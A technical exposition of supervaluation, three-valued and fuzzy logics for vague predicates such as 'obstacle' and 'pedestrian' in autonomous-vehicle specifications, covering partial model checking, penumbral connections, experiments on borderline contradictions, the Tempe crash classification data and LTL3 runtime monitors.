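Supervaluation has no table from which to read off the value of "A or B". "The 10 cm block is an obstacle or it is an obstacle" is neither true nor false, while "the 10 cm block is an obstacle or it is not" is true, although all the parts have the same status. Strong Kleene logic treats the middle status as a third value and computes every compound from the values of its parts:

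| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | middle | middle | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| middle | middle | middle | middle |
| middle | false | false | middle |
| false | false | false | false |

The order of A and B makes no difference. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves the middle value unchanged, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

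In Kleene's logic, a compound statement gets a definite value only when its definite parts already force one. This makes evaluation easy, but "p or not p" has the middle value whenever p does. No statement is logically true in this logic, because a statement whose basic parts all have the middle value has it too. "If the 8 cm block is an obstacle, so is the 10 cm block" also gets the middle value, although it is true on every cut-off. Kleene's tables never contradict supervaluation in these cases, but they leave more statements undecided.

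Supervaluation and Kleene's tables often agree. *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* (Lawry, 2015) considers supervaluations in which each borderline statement can be made true or false independently of the others. These give the same value as Kleene's tables to every sentence that has "not" only in front of basic statements and never contains the same basic statement both with and without "not". An example is "The block is not an obstacle, or the vehicle brakes".

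### Degrees from weighted boundaries

Under supervaluation, a 14 cm block and a 6 cm block are both borderline obstacles, although most of the cut-offs make the 14 cm block an obstacle and few make the 6 cm block one. Hans Kamp proposed in 1975 that the precisifications could be weighted, so that a statement's degree of truth is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true.

Suppose all cut-offs from 5 to 15 cm have equal weight. A block of height h in this range counts as an obstacle under the cut-offs from 5 cm up to h, which make up (h − 5)/10 of the total. This fraction gives the straight-line membership curve from the previous section. The S-shaped curve comes from weights that are highest at 10 cm and fall to zero at both ends. Choosing a membership curve is therefore equivalent to choosing weights for the cut-offs.

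The degrees of compound statements no longer depend on a t-norm. "The 10 cm block is an obstacle and it is not" has degree 0 because no cut-off makes it true, whereas the minimum rule with 1 − a for "not" gives 0.5. In the sorites series, "if the 100 mm block is an obstacle, so is the 99 mm block" fails only for cut-offs within that one millimetre, so it has degree 0.99. The claim that every step holds has degree 0, because every cut-off makes one step false. Łukasiewicz's "and" also gave 0 for the hundred steps combined, but here the result follows from the cut-offs.

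Lawry models the blurred edge of a category as a probability distribution over possible precise boundaries, which expresses uncertainty about the conventions of the language. If the weights are read this way, 0.5 for the 10 cm block is the chance that the convention counts it as an obstacle, and the block's status is unknown rather than borderline. Lawry thinks that vagueness involves both this uncertainty and real borderline cases, and so assigns probabilities to whole three-valued descriptions. Each statement then has a lower value, the probability that it is true, and an upper value, the probability that it is not false. If a team thinks it equally likely that the borderline range is 5 to 15 cm or 8 to 12 cm, "this is an obstacle" has a lower value of 0.5 and an upper value of 1 for a 13 cm block. For a 10 cm block, which is borderline either way, the values are 0 and 1.

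### Two semantics for partial models

Researchers in program verification arrived at the same pair of semantics while working on a practical problem. A model checker searches all the states that a system can reach, but there are often too many, so engineers check a partial or simplified model. In *Generalized Model Checking* (2000), Bruns and Godefroid represented such a model as a partial Kripke structure, which consists of states, transitions between them, and a label of true, false or unknown for each basic statement in each state. A driving recording is a simple case, with one state per frame. In their work "unknown" stands for missing information, but the calculations are the same if it stands for a borderline case.

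Their first method evaluates a requirement with Kleene's tables and needs no new software:

1. Rewrite the requirement so that "not" stands only in front of basic statements, and replace each "not p" with a new basic statement, "non-p", whose label is the opposite of p's.
2. Run an ordinary model checker with every unknown label set to true (the optimistic run). If the requirement fails, its value is false.
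3. Run it again with every unknown label set to false (the pessimistic run). If the requirement holds, its value is true. Otherwise it is unknown.

Suppose a vehicle meets blocks of 20, 10 and 3 cm and brakes only for the tallest. The requirement becomes "always, the block is a non-obstacle or the vehicle brakes". The optimistic run passes because it counts the 10 cm block as a non-obstacle. The pessimistic run fails at that block, so the result is unknown. If the vehicle had driven into the 20 cm block, even the optimistic run would have failed.

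The method needs at most two runs, so it is essentially as efficient as ordinary model checking. But neither run corresponds to any way of drawing the boundary. In the optimistic run, the 10 cm block counts as both an obstacle and a non-obstacle, and in the pessimistic run it counts as neither, so "obstacle or non-obstacle" passes the optimistic run and fails the pessimistic one.

Bruns and Godefroid therefore defined a second, "thorough" semantics. A completion is an ordinary model that agrees with the partial one wherever the partial one has a definite label. Under thorough semantics, a requirement is true if it holds in all completions, false if it fails in all of them, and unknown otherwise. This has the form of supervaluation, with completions in place of precisifications. Unlike evaluation with Kleene's tables, it also meets Fine's condition that an unsettled statement can go either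 way.

*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) gives an example where this helps. A program sets x to 1 and y to 0, then replaces x with 2·f(x) and y with f(y), where f is an unknown function, and finally restores the initial values. The requirement is that y is odd at the second step and that, at every step, x is odd or y is not. At the second step x is even whatever f does, so y would have to be both odd and not odd. Evaluation with Kleene's tables returns "unknown", while the thorough value is false. A standard tool would have tried to refine the model by analysing the code of f, if it was available.

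### The cost of considering every completion

To find a thorough value, a tool answers two questions: whether some completion satisfies the requirement, and whether some completion violates it. Bruns and Godefroid call this kind of question generalized model checking. If the model is complete, it is ordinary model checking. If every label is unknown, it becomes satisfiability, the question whether any model at all could meet the requirement. The thorough method can therefore never be easier than either of these problems. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, lists how the cost grows with the length of the formula:

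| Logic | Ordinary or Kleene-style checking | Satisfiability | Generalized model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| CTL (branching futures) | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Bruns and Godefroid originally put the LTL problem in EXPTIME (exponential time). Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof and showed that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time). For a fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and linearly for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

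Much of this complexity comes from a broad definition of "completion", which lets a completion split one state of the partial model into several and label them differently, depending on how the system got there. Godefroid and Piterman's proof uses this freedom by treating a completion as a strategy that chooses its outputs in response to all the inputs so far. If models are compared only by the sequences of labels they can produce, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, which means it needs exponential memory. *Partial Model Checking and Partial Model Synthesis in LTL Using a Tableau-Based Approach* (Cerrito, Goranko and Paillocher, 2023) also studies completions that keep the states fixed and only fill in their labels. For these completions, the LTL problems are PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary model checking.

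For many requirements, the extra effort does not change the result. Godefroid reports that, once a formula is rewritten so that "not" stands only in front of basic statements, the two semantics agree if no basic statement occurs both with and without "not". This matches Lawry's result for sentences without "always" and "eventually". The braking requirement from the first section meets this condition, because "pedestrian" and "in the path" occur only with "not" and "braking" occurs only without it. The requirement that an object keep its class from one frame to the next does not meet it, because "if it is a pedestrian now, it is a pedestrian in the next frame" uses "pedestrian" both with and without "not" when applied to every frame.

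### Supervaluation with a theorem prover

In *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, Yorsh, Reps and colleagues call their method "supervaluational semantics". They study programs that build linked lists and similar structures in memory. One three-valued diagram can stand for infinitely many memory states, such as all lists with at least two elements, so a tool can't test them one at a time.

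Their procedure first turns the diagram into a formula that is true of exactly the memory states the diagram represents. It then calls a theorem prover at most twice. The answer is 1 if the formula implies the query, 0 if it implies the query's negation, and 1/2 otherwise. For the diagram of lists with at least two elements, evaluation with Kleene's tables gives 1/2 for "the first element has a successor", but the theorem prover SPASS proved that the answer is 1.

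The prover was less successful with "the list has a last element". This is true of every list that fits in a computer's memory, but SPASS also allows infinite lists, so the procedure returned 1/2. With an imperfect prover, an answer of 1/2 can mean either that the statement is true in some memory states and false in others, or that the prover failed to find a proof. Answers of 1 and 0 remain reliable.

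The formula also contains what Yorsh and colleagues call an integrity formula, which excludes diagrams that no real memory could match. For example, it requires a program variable to point to at most one memory cell. They call structures that satisfy the integrity formula "admissible". A specification with vague words needs a similar constraint.

### Holding the boundary fixed

A completion normally fills in each unknown label independently of the others. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) includes a model of a vacuum-cleaning robot for which this is appropriate. The designer has not yet decided whether the robot sucks up dust while moving, and this decision leaves the designer free to choose other labels in other states.

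Borderline cases of one word are not independent in this way. Suppose a vehicle meets two identical 10 cm blocks, brakes for the first and drives over the second. The requirement is to brake for obstacles and only for obstacles, since needless hard braking is also dangerous. If the cut-off is 10 cm or less, both blocks are obstacles and the vehicle should have braked for the second. If the cut-off is higher, neither is an obstacle and it should not have braked for the first. The requirement is therefore superfalse, and the team can fail the vehicle without choosing a cut-off. Thorough semantics with free completions instead returns "unknown", because a completion may label the first block an obstacle and the second a non-obstacle, which would make the vehicle's behaviour correct. Evaluation with Kleene's tables also returns "unknown".

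The same thing happens over time. Suppose the person astride the bicycle at the red light keeps still for 50 frames. Each of the three rules for "cyclist" gives the same answer in every frame, so "this person's class never changes" is supertrue. Free completions allow 2⁵⁰ labellings, and in all but two of them the person switches between pedestrian and cyclist at least once.

The remedy is to write the links between cases into the check, as Yorsh and colleagues do with their integrity formula. For debris, the formula can be "there is one cut-off between 5 and 15 cm, and in every frame an object is an obstacle exactly if it is at least that high". A theorem prover can then test whether this formula implies the requirement or its negation. For a single recording, an ordinary checker is enough. If the recording contains k different borderline heights, the cut-offs can divide them in at most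 k + 1 ways, so k + 1 runs cover every case. For the simple requirement "brake for obstacles", two runs are enough, because a vehicle that passes with a cut-off of 5 cm passes with every cut-off, and one that fails with 15 cm fails with every cut-off. Supervaluation then amounts to checking two plain cut-offs and calling the result inconclusive if the two results differ.

Links for "pedestrian" are harder to write. "A person in the same posture has the same class" is safe, but two frames of a moving person never show exactly the same posture. If the team changes "the same posture" to "nearly the same posture", it writes the tolerance principle into the check. No labelling then satisfies the formula for the recording of someone getting onto a bicycle, because the first and last frames clearly belong to different classes. A contradictory formula implies everything, so the procedure would return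 1 for both "the vehicle brakes" and "the vehicle never brakes". A team therefore has to confirm that at least one labelling satisfies its constraints before it trusts any result.

One workable constraint is that the class changes exactly once while the person gets on the bicycle. If frame 10 is the last clear pedestrian and frame 40 the first clear cyclist, the change can come at any frame from 11 to 40, which gives 30 labellings to check. Someone still has to choose frames 10 and 40, even though the neighbouring frames look almost the same.

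## Compound predicates when each part is borderline

Suppose a vehicle must slow down for anyone who is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and it meets a person with one leg over the frame of a bicycle. Neither word clearly applies, but the vehicle should still slow down, because the only doubt is which of the two fits. A semantics that derives the status of "pedestrian or cyclist" from the status of each part can easily fail to give this result.

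Fine raised the problem with a blob of colour on the border between red and pink. "The blob is red" is neither true nor false, and so is "the blob is pink". But "the blob is red and pink" is false, because nothing can be both, and "the blob is red or pink" is true, because a shade in that range has to be one or the other. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, although its parts have the same status as those of "the blob is red and pink".

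Fine calls a logical link between borderline statements a penumbral connection, after the penumbra, a word's region of borderline cases. No three-valued table can capture such links, because "and" would have to turn two middle values into "false" for one pair of statements and into the middle value for another. Fine compares this with possibility. Two statements that could each be true or false may be impossible together, so nobody expects to determine with a table whether a combination is possible from the possibility of its parts.

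The link between red and pink is external, meaning that it holds between different predicates. An internal link holds between borderline cases of one predicate. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Perceptual predicates have both kinds of link. "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" exclude each other (external), and if a piece of debris is an obstacle, so is a taller one (internal).

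### A person halfway onto a bicycle

In this example, the person with one leg over the frame is a pedestrian to degree 0.5 and a cyclist to degree 0.5, and the road is wet to degree 0.5. If a statement is true to degree a, the table gives its negation degree 1 − a. The supervaluation column assumes that, on every precisification, a person with a bicycle is either a pedestrian or a cyclist but not both, and that the boundary of "wet" varies independently of the boundary between pedestrian and cyclist.

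| Statement | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | supertrue |
| pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | superfalse |
| pedestrian and not pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | superfalse |
| pedestrian and pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | neither |
| pedestrian or wet road | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | neither |

When "pedestrian" has a degree of 0.5, Gödel and product logic with their own "not" give "pedestrian and not pedestrian" a degree of 0, but they give "pedestrian or not pedestrian" a degree of only 0.5.

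Łukasiewicz's operators match supervaluation in the first three rows, but they also give extreme values in the last two, where nothing justifies them. Both errors could do harm in a specification. Suppose one team writes "if there is a pedestrian, brake", and another adds "pedestrian" to the condition without noticing that it is already there. A vehicle that doesn't brake for the half-mounted person satisfies the original rule to degree 0.5, but it satisfies the rule with the repeated word to degree 1, because the repetition lowers the condition's degree to 0. The rule "if there is a pedestrian or the road is wet, slow down" has the opposite problem. Its condition has degree 1 when this person is near a damp road, so a vehicle that keeps its speed satisfies the rule to degree 0, the same as one that ignores a clear pedestrian in pouring rain.

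The truth-functionality objection to fuzzy logic applies whichever t-norm is used. "Pedestrian or cyclist" should have degree 1 and "pedestrian or pedestrian" should have degree 0.5, but any rule that uses only the degrees of the parts must give both the same degree, because the parts all have degree 0.5.

### What each t-norm assumes

The weighted boundaries of the previous section give a statement a degree equal to the total weight of the precisifications that make it true. By that measure, each t-norm gives the right result in a different case. No precisification makes the half-mounted person both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so that conjunction has degree 0, which is the Łukasiewicz value. "Pedestrian and pedestrian" is true wherever "pedestrian" is, so it has degree 0.5, the minimum. If the boundary of "wet" is independent of the boundary of "pedestrian", "pedestrian and wet road" has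 degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the product.

A specification that uses one t-norm for every "and" assumes the same link between every pair of predicates. Whatever the real link is, the weight of "A and B" lies between Łukasiewicz's value and the minimum. A team that doesn't know the link can compute both values and report the range, which is 0 to 0.5 when A and B each have weight 0.5.

For internal connections, fuzzy logic does much better. On the straight-line curve for "obstacle", a 9 cm piece of debris has degree 0.4 and an 11 cm piece has degree 0.6:

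| Statement | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | "Not a, or b" | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the 9 cm piece is an obstacle, so is the 11 cm piece | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | supertrue |
| If the 11 cm piece is an obstacle, so is the 9 cm piece | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | neither |

Supervaluation makes the first conditional supertrue because no cut-off height puts the lower piece in and leaves the higher one out. Łukasiewicz's conditional gives it the value 1 and gives its converse 0.8. Weighted boundaries also give the converse 0.8, because it fails only for cut-offs above 9 cm and up to 11 cm, which carry 0.2 of the total weight. The two methods match for any two objects on one scale, because the cut-offs that make A true and B false have a weight of a − b if a is larger and 0 otherwise, and subtracting this weight from 1 gives Łukasiewicz's formula.

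Plain supervaluation would assign "neither" to the converse and to "if the 14 cm piece is an obstacle, so is the 6 cm piece", which has degree 0.2. The fuzzy calculation is more useful to a team that wants to know how close a conditional is to being true.

The fuzzy result depends on the curve never falling as height increases. If a team estimates the curve from a small survey and gets 0.5 for 9 cm and 0.45 for 11 cm, the first conditional drops to 0.95 with Łukasiewicz's operator and to 0.45 with Gödel's.

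### Replies to the objection

One reply is that fuzzy logic offers more than one "and" and one "or". In Łukasiewicz's logic, a specifier can define the minimum by using Łukasiewicz's "and" to join A with "if A then B". If A has degree 0.6 and B has degree 0.4, the conditional has degree 0.8, and the whole has degree 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The specifier can also define the maximum. Łukasiewicz's "or" can then be used for "pedestrian or cyclist", two words that divide the cases between them, and the maximum for "pedestrian or wet road".

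This works, but someone has to know how the two predicates are linked before choosing the operator. A team would also have to impose a separate rule that the two degrees add up to exactly 1, because only then does the operator give both 1 for "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0 for "pedestrian and cyclist". If the half-mounted person is a pedestrian to degree 0.4 and a cyclist to degree 0.5, "pedestrian or cyclist" comes to 0.9. If both degrees are 0.6, "pedestrian and cyclist" comes to 0.2.

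*Truth-Functional and Penumbral Intuitions* (Oms 2010) examines Jamie Tappenden's reply on behalf of three-valued logic. Tappenden keeps the strong Kleene tables, so "if John is tall, Joe is" has no truth value when both men are borderline, even if Joe is taller. Tappenden says it seems true because of how we use such sentences. If somebody who knows both heights says that John is tall and Joe isn't, we answer, "Look, if John is tall, Joe is." This corrects a mistake about the word "tall", and to do that the sentence only has to be one that no admissible sharpening makes false. Tappenden calls this "articulating" a sentence, as opposed to asserting it, and thinks we confuse the two.

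Rosanna Keefe objected that the same account could justify uttering a false sentence, provided it conveyed the intended message. Oms answers that articulating a sentence shows that its negation cannot be true, and articulating a false sentence would not show this.

Tappenden's account suits a labelling guide. A reviewer can use the rule "Never label one person both pedestrian and cyclist" to correct an annotator without working out its truth value for a particular image. The account is less useful for a tool that has to evaluate "everyone in the path is a pedestrian or a cyclist" on a recording, because the Kleene tables still return the middle value.

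A third reply is to question the evidence. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, traces the objection from Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s to recent work and says that several rebuttals have failed to settle it. In the form Smith discusses, the objection is that fuzzy logic conflicts with how speakers ordinarily use compound statements about borderline cases, a claim that experiments can test.

### How people judge borderline contradictions

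Fine took it as obvious that "P and not P" is false even when P is borderline. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested this by showing 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. In the first pair the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed, and in the last it touched the square. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One group rated "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and another rated a sentence saying that the circle neither is near the square nor isn't near it. Two more groups rated shortened versions, such as "the circle both is and isn't near the square".

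Average agreement was highest for the third pair, at 4.1, and lower towards both ends. This average is lower than most students' highest ratings because their ratings peaked at different pairs. Most students gave some pair a 6 or a 7, and the most common highest rating was 7. These ratings are harder to reconcile than the average with the minimum rule, which makes a contradiction half true at most. The ratings of 76 students rose to a peak and fell again. Only 14 students answered 1 for every pair, as one would expect if a contradiction is never even slightly true.

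The students may have given "near" one meaning in the first half of the sentence and another in the second. The shortened sentences count against the simplest version of this explanation, because they contain "near the square" only once and yet received ratings with the same humped shape. Ripley concludes that two explanations fit the data best, one that the students were not really agreeing with a contradiction, and the other that the contradictions are at least partly true.

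Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), used a picture of a police line-up with five men between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall. For each man, 76 students at Simon Fraser University marked four statements as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The answers for the man of 5 feet 11 inches show the borderline:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
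| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |

The other two statements were that he is "tall and not tall" and that he is "neither tall nor not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier report that the students readily accepted the first. In the table, more students called "he is not tall" false than called "he is tall" true. A team that asked people about "pedestrian" in the same way could therefore not get the result for "not a pedestrian" by subtracting the "pedestrian" result from 100%.

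Small differences in wording can change such results. In an earlier study of Italian speakers, Bonini and colleagues asked one group for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man "tall" and another group for the greatest height that makes it false. The averages were 179.55 cm and 164.13 cm. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* (2011), noticed that the answer blank was worded differently from the question. It was for a height from which a man counts as tall, which need not be the smallest such height, so someone who draws the line at 170 cm could truthfully write 180 cm. They gave English versions of the original questions to 283 students and unambiguous versions to 158 others, and the revised questions produced very different results from the Italian study. They also ran an experiment on three forms of negation, since "John is not tall" and "it is not the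 case that John is tall" may mean different things in a borderline case.

Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, survey this research and find that speakers tend to favour "both" or "neither" for borderline cases. This weakens the objection that fuzzy logic is wrong because ordinary speakers reject borderline contradictions. It also gives little support to the minimum rule, because many of Ripley's students agreed fully rather than by half. People may judge "pedestrian and cyclist" differently, because it combines two different words, whereas Ripley's sentences and the line-up statements combined a word with its own negation.

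A specification can depart from ordinary usage. If a system counts road users or chooses one braking rule for each, its designers have good reason to make the classes mutually exclusive, even if passers-by would put the half-mounted person in both.

### The Tempe crash

Software that switches between two labels might seem easy to make safe with a rule about "pedestrian or cyclist", which would stay true through every switch. The data from the Uber crash in Tempe test this idea. The NTSB report lists the labels that the software gave to Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The last column applies the disjunction to them, counting the software's label "bicycle" as "cyclist":

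| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | "Pedestrian or cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | false |
| 5.2 | other | static | false |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static, then along the left lane | false |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static or along the left lane | false |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static, then along the left lane | true |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path | false |
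| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | true |

The disjunction "pedestrian or cyclist" would have been false for the first three seconds, true for 1.1 seconds, false again for 0.3 seconds and then true until impact. The software never used the label "pedestrian". A penumbral connection guarantees that the disjunction is true of a person on the border between the two classes, but Herzberg was clearly a pedestrian, and the software at times wrongly classified her as neither.

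The rule also required the person to be in the vehicle's path, and the software's path predictions were less reliable because it discarded an object's history each time it changed the label. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software treated an object labelled "other" as static, but predicted that one labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough would move along its lane. When the disjunction first became true, at 2.6 seconds, the software still predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. "A pedestrian or cyclist is fully in the path" became true only at 1.2 seconds.

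If the designers had let the software keep an object's history as long as it classified the object as a "pedestrian or cyclist", it would have started a history 2.6 seconds before impact and lost it at 1.5 seconds. The only disjunction that held from first detection to impact was "vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other", which just means that something was there.

Uber's change after the crash doesn't rely on anything stronger. The revised software uses all previous locations of a tracked object, even when its class changes. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. That version included other changes and classified her correctly, so the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed.

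### Writing the links down

Supervaluation made "pedestrian or cyclist" supertrue of the half-mounted person only because the precisifications already linked the two predicates. Tappenden's example of a word without such links, which Oms retells, is "tung". It applies to anything over 200 kg, does not apply to anything under 100 kg, and has no other rules. "Heavy" could have the same clear cases, but if a 150 kg object is heavy, so is a 160 kg one, whereas someone may sharpen "tung" to apply to the 150 kg object and not the 160 kg one.

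A specification that lists only clear cases of "obstacle" therefore defines a word like "tung". A tool may then count the 9 cm piece as an obstacle but not the 11 cm piece, and the conditional that was supertrue in the earlier table is neither true nor false. The single cut-off height in the previous section's formula prevents this.

External links are easier to forget, because different people may write the definitions of the two words. The previous section had three rules for when someone becomes a cyclist: a foot on a pedal, a leg across the frame, or both feet off the ground. Suppose one engineer lists these as the possible points where "cyclist" begins, another lists them as the possible points where "pedestrian" ends, and a tool combines the lists freely. This gives nine precisifications. For a person standing astride a bicycle with both feet on the ground, five of them give exactly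 one class and two give both. The other two give neither, so "pedestrian or cyclist" is no longer supertrue. If the specification adds that one class ends where the other begins, only three precisifications remain and the disjunction is supertrue again.

A team also can't rely on the meaning of the words to supply the link. In *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, Fodor and Lepore object to supervaluation in general because, they argue, a sentence whose meaning makes it borderline can't become true or false without a change in that meaning. They accept that people can stipulate how to count a case for some purpose, but point out that such stipulations often ignore conceptual links, as when a school-lunch programme counts ketchup as a vegetable. A specification is a stipulation of this kind, so its definitions can each be usable and still allow a person to be in both classes or in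 neither.

The added link also needs the right scope. "Everyone with a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is reasonable for someone getting on the bicycle, but "every person on the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is wrong for a motorcyclist. If the team writes the broader version, the tool will treat it as true in every precisification, and no result will reveal the mistake.

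## Inconclusive verdicts from runtime monitors

Most of the evaluations so far assumed a complete recording. A runtime monitor checks the recording while the vehicle is still driving, so it needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", even if every word in the requirement is precise. For example, if a pedestrian appeared one frame ago and the vehicle has not braked, the monitor cannot yet report a pass or a failure.

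A runtime monitor is a program that reads the states of a running system one at a time and returns a verdict on a requirement after each. It can also process a finished recording this way. A monitor checks only the run that takes place, whereas model checking covers every run that a model of the system allows. A monitor can therefore work without a model of the system, as Bollig explains in *Runtime Verification* (2026).

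### Three verdicts for an unfinished recording

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined a three-valued semantics called LTL3. It keeps the formulas of LTL and evaluates them on the frames received so far. Let u be those frames and σ any infinite sequence of frames that could follow. The value of a formula after u is:

- true if u followed by σ satisfies the formula for every σ
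- false if u followed by σ satisfies it for no σ
- inconclusive otherwise

One example is a common fault in C++ programs, where a thread starts before the program has finished its initialisation. The requirement is that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. The verdict becomes permanently true if initialisation finishes first and permanently false if a thread starts first. Before either event, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to return true or false at this stage, although both outcomes are still possible.

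LTL3 has the same form as supervaluation, with possible futures in place of possible boundaries. Before the first frame arrives, "the first frame shows a pedestrian" is inconclusive, and so is its negation. "It shows a pedestrian or it does not" is already true because it holds in every future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) use a formula of this kind in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* to prove that the verdicts on a formula's parts do not always determine its LTL3 verdict. The two approaches differ in what observation can settle, since each new frame rules out the futures that begin differently but cannot rule out a cut-off height for "obstacle".

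### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues construct the monitor from Büchi automata. These are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences and accept those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The construction has five steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for the requirement and another for its negation.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which it can still accept some continuation.
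3. Use the marked states as accepting states for finite recordings. The first automaton now accepts the recordings that could still satisfy the requirement, and the second accepts those that could still violate it.
4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each recording leads to exactly one state.
5. Run them side by side and merge equivalent states. The output is false if the first automaton rejects the recording, true if the second rejects it, and inconclusive if both accept it.

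Steps 1 and 4 can each increase the size exponentially, so the monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Some formulas require a deterministic monitor of that size. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second increase in their implementation by skipping step 4 and tracking all the states the automata could be in.

The monitor for the braking requirement is small. With "pedestrian in the path" as a single basic statement, it has four states:

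- *Nothing due*: the starting state.
- *Due in 2*: a pedestrian was in the path and the vehicle did not brake in that frame.
- *Due in 1*: the next frame passed without braking too.
- *Violated*: so did the one after that. The monitor never leaves this state.

Braking at any point before "violated" returns the monitor to "nothing due". The first three states give the inconclusive verdict and the fourth gives false. No state gives true, because "always" covers all future frames, so even a vehicle that brakes perfectly for a year gets an inconclusive verdict in every frame. For a vehicle to be able to pass, the requirement must cover a limited range of frames. If it covers only pedestrians in frames 0 to 999, a vehicle that meets it gets the verdict true by frame 1001 at the latest, when the last deadline expires.

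### Requirements that never get a verdict

The requirement "every pedestrian in the path is eventually braked for" sets no deadline. A finite recording cannot violate it, since the vehicle could still brake in the next frame, or satisfy it, since the vehicle could ignore the next pedestrian. An LTL3 monitor therefore always returns "inconclusive". Replacing "eventually" with "within two frames" lets the monitor return false after three frames without braking.

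Bauer and colleagues call a recording good if every continuation satisfies the requirement, bad if none does, and ugly if no finite continuation can make it good or bad. A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly recordings. Every safety property is monitorable, including the two-frame requirement. So is every requirement that can always be confirmed from a finite recording when it holds, such as "the vehicle brakes at some point". But Bauer and colleagues tested 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns and found that 43 were not monitorable.

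The 2008 paper divides the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", which gives a four-valued logic called RV-LTL. If LTL3 returns true or false, RV-LTL does too. Otherwise, its verdict depends on whether the formula would be true if the recording had ended with the latest frame. "Eventually A" is then presumably false if A has not happened, and "always A" is presumably true if A has not failed. For "every pedestrian is eventually braked for", the verdict is "presumably false" while a pedestrian is waiting for the vehicle to brake and "presumably true" once it has braked. In the two-frame monitor, "nothing due" becomes presumably true and the two "due" states become presumably false.

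"Presumably" does not express a probability here. Even if a vehicle has always braked exactly two frames after a pedestrian appeared, the monitor returns "presumably false" in the first two frames of every new encounter.

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) instead grades violations by how they are spread over time. For "the pedestrian is always detected", its five truth values distinguish detection in every frame, in all but finitely many, in infinitely many with infinitely many misses, in only finitely many, and in none. A single missed frame rules out the highest value, but the next one is still possible. All the formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested are monitorable under this semantics. However, the five values do not help with a vague word, because "detected" must still be true or false in each frame.

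*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the inconclusive verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain, which moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, and that every possible move has a probability of at least p. It requires knowing p, but not the number of states or the exact probabilities of the moves.

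The monitor records the system's states and moves. Once the system returns to a state it has already visited, the monitor identifies the group of states the system is now circulating among. It predicts that the system will stay in this group and keep visiting all of its states. Such a run satisfies the requirement with probability 0 or 1, so the verdict is always true or false. The prediction can be wrong only if the group has an exit that the system has not yet taken. If the system has made at least m moves from every state in the group, the observations are at least (1/(1 − p))^m times as likely under the best-fitting chain without an exit as under any chain with one.

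With p = 0.01, this ratio is about 2.7 for m = 100 and about 23,000 for m = 1,000. Early predictions can be wrong, but with probability 1 all predictions after some point are correct, and the confidence then grows without limit. It grows slowly if rare events matter. If p is one in a million, a ratio of 10 requires about 2.3 million visits to each state. The assumptions suit a controller with a few operating modes better than a street, where the same scene rarely recurs and nobody knows the probability of the rarest event.

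### Recordings with gaps

A monitor may also have incomplete information about the past. In this case, Bollig's definition considers every run compatible with the observations, and the verdict is definite only if all these runs give the same result. *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (2024) applies the same idea to lost events by giving a damaged recording the most specific verdict that covers all the recordings it may have come from.

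For the braking monitor, one can do this by tracking a set of states:

1. Begin with a set that contains only "nothing due".
2. When a fully labelled frame arrives, replace each state in the set with its successor.
3. When a frame is missing or a label is open, replace each state with its successors under all the labels that the frame could have.
4. Return true if all states in the set give true, false if all give false, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
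5. Go back to step 2 for the next frame.

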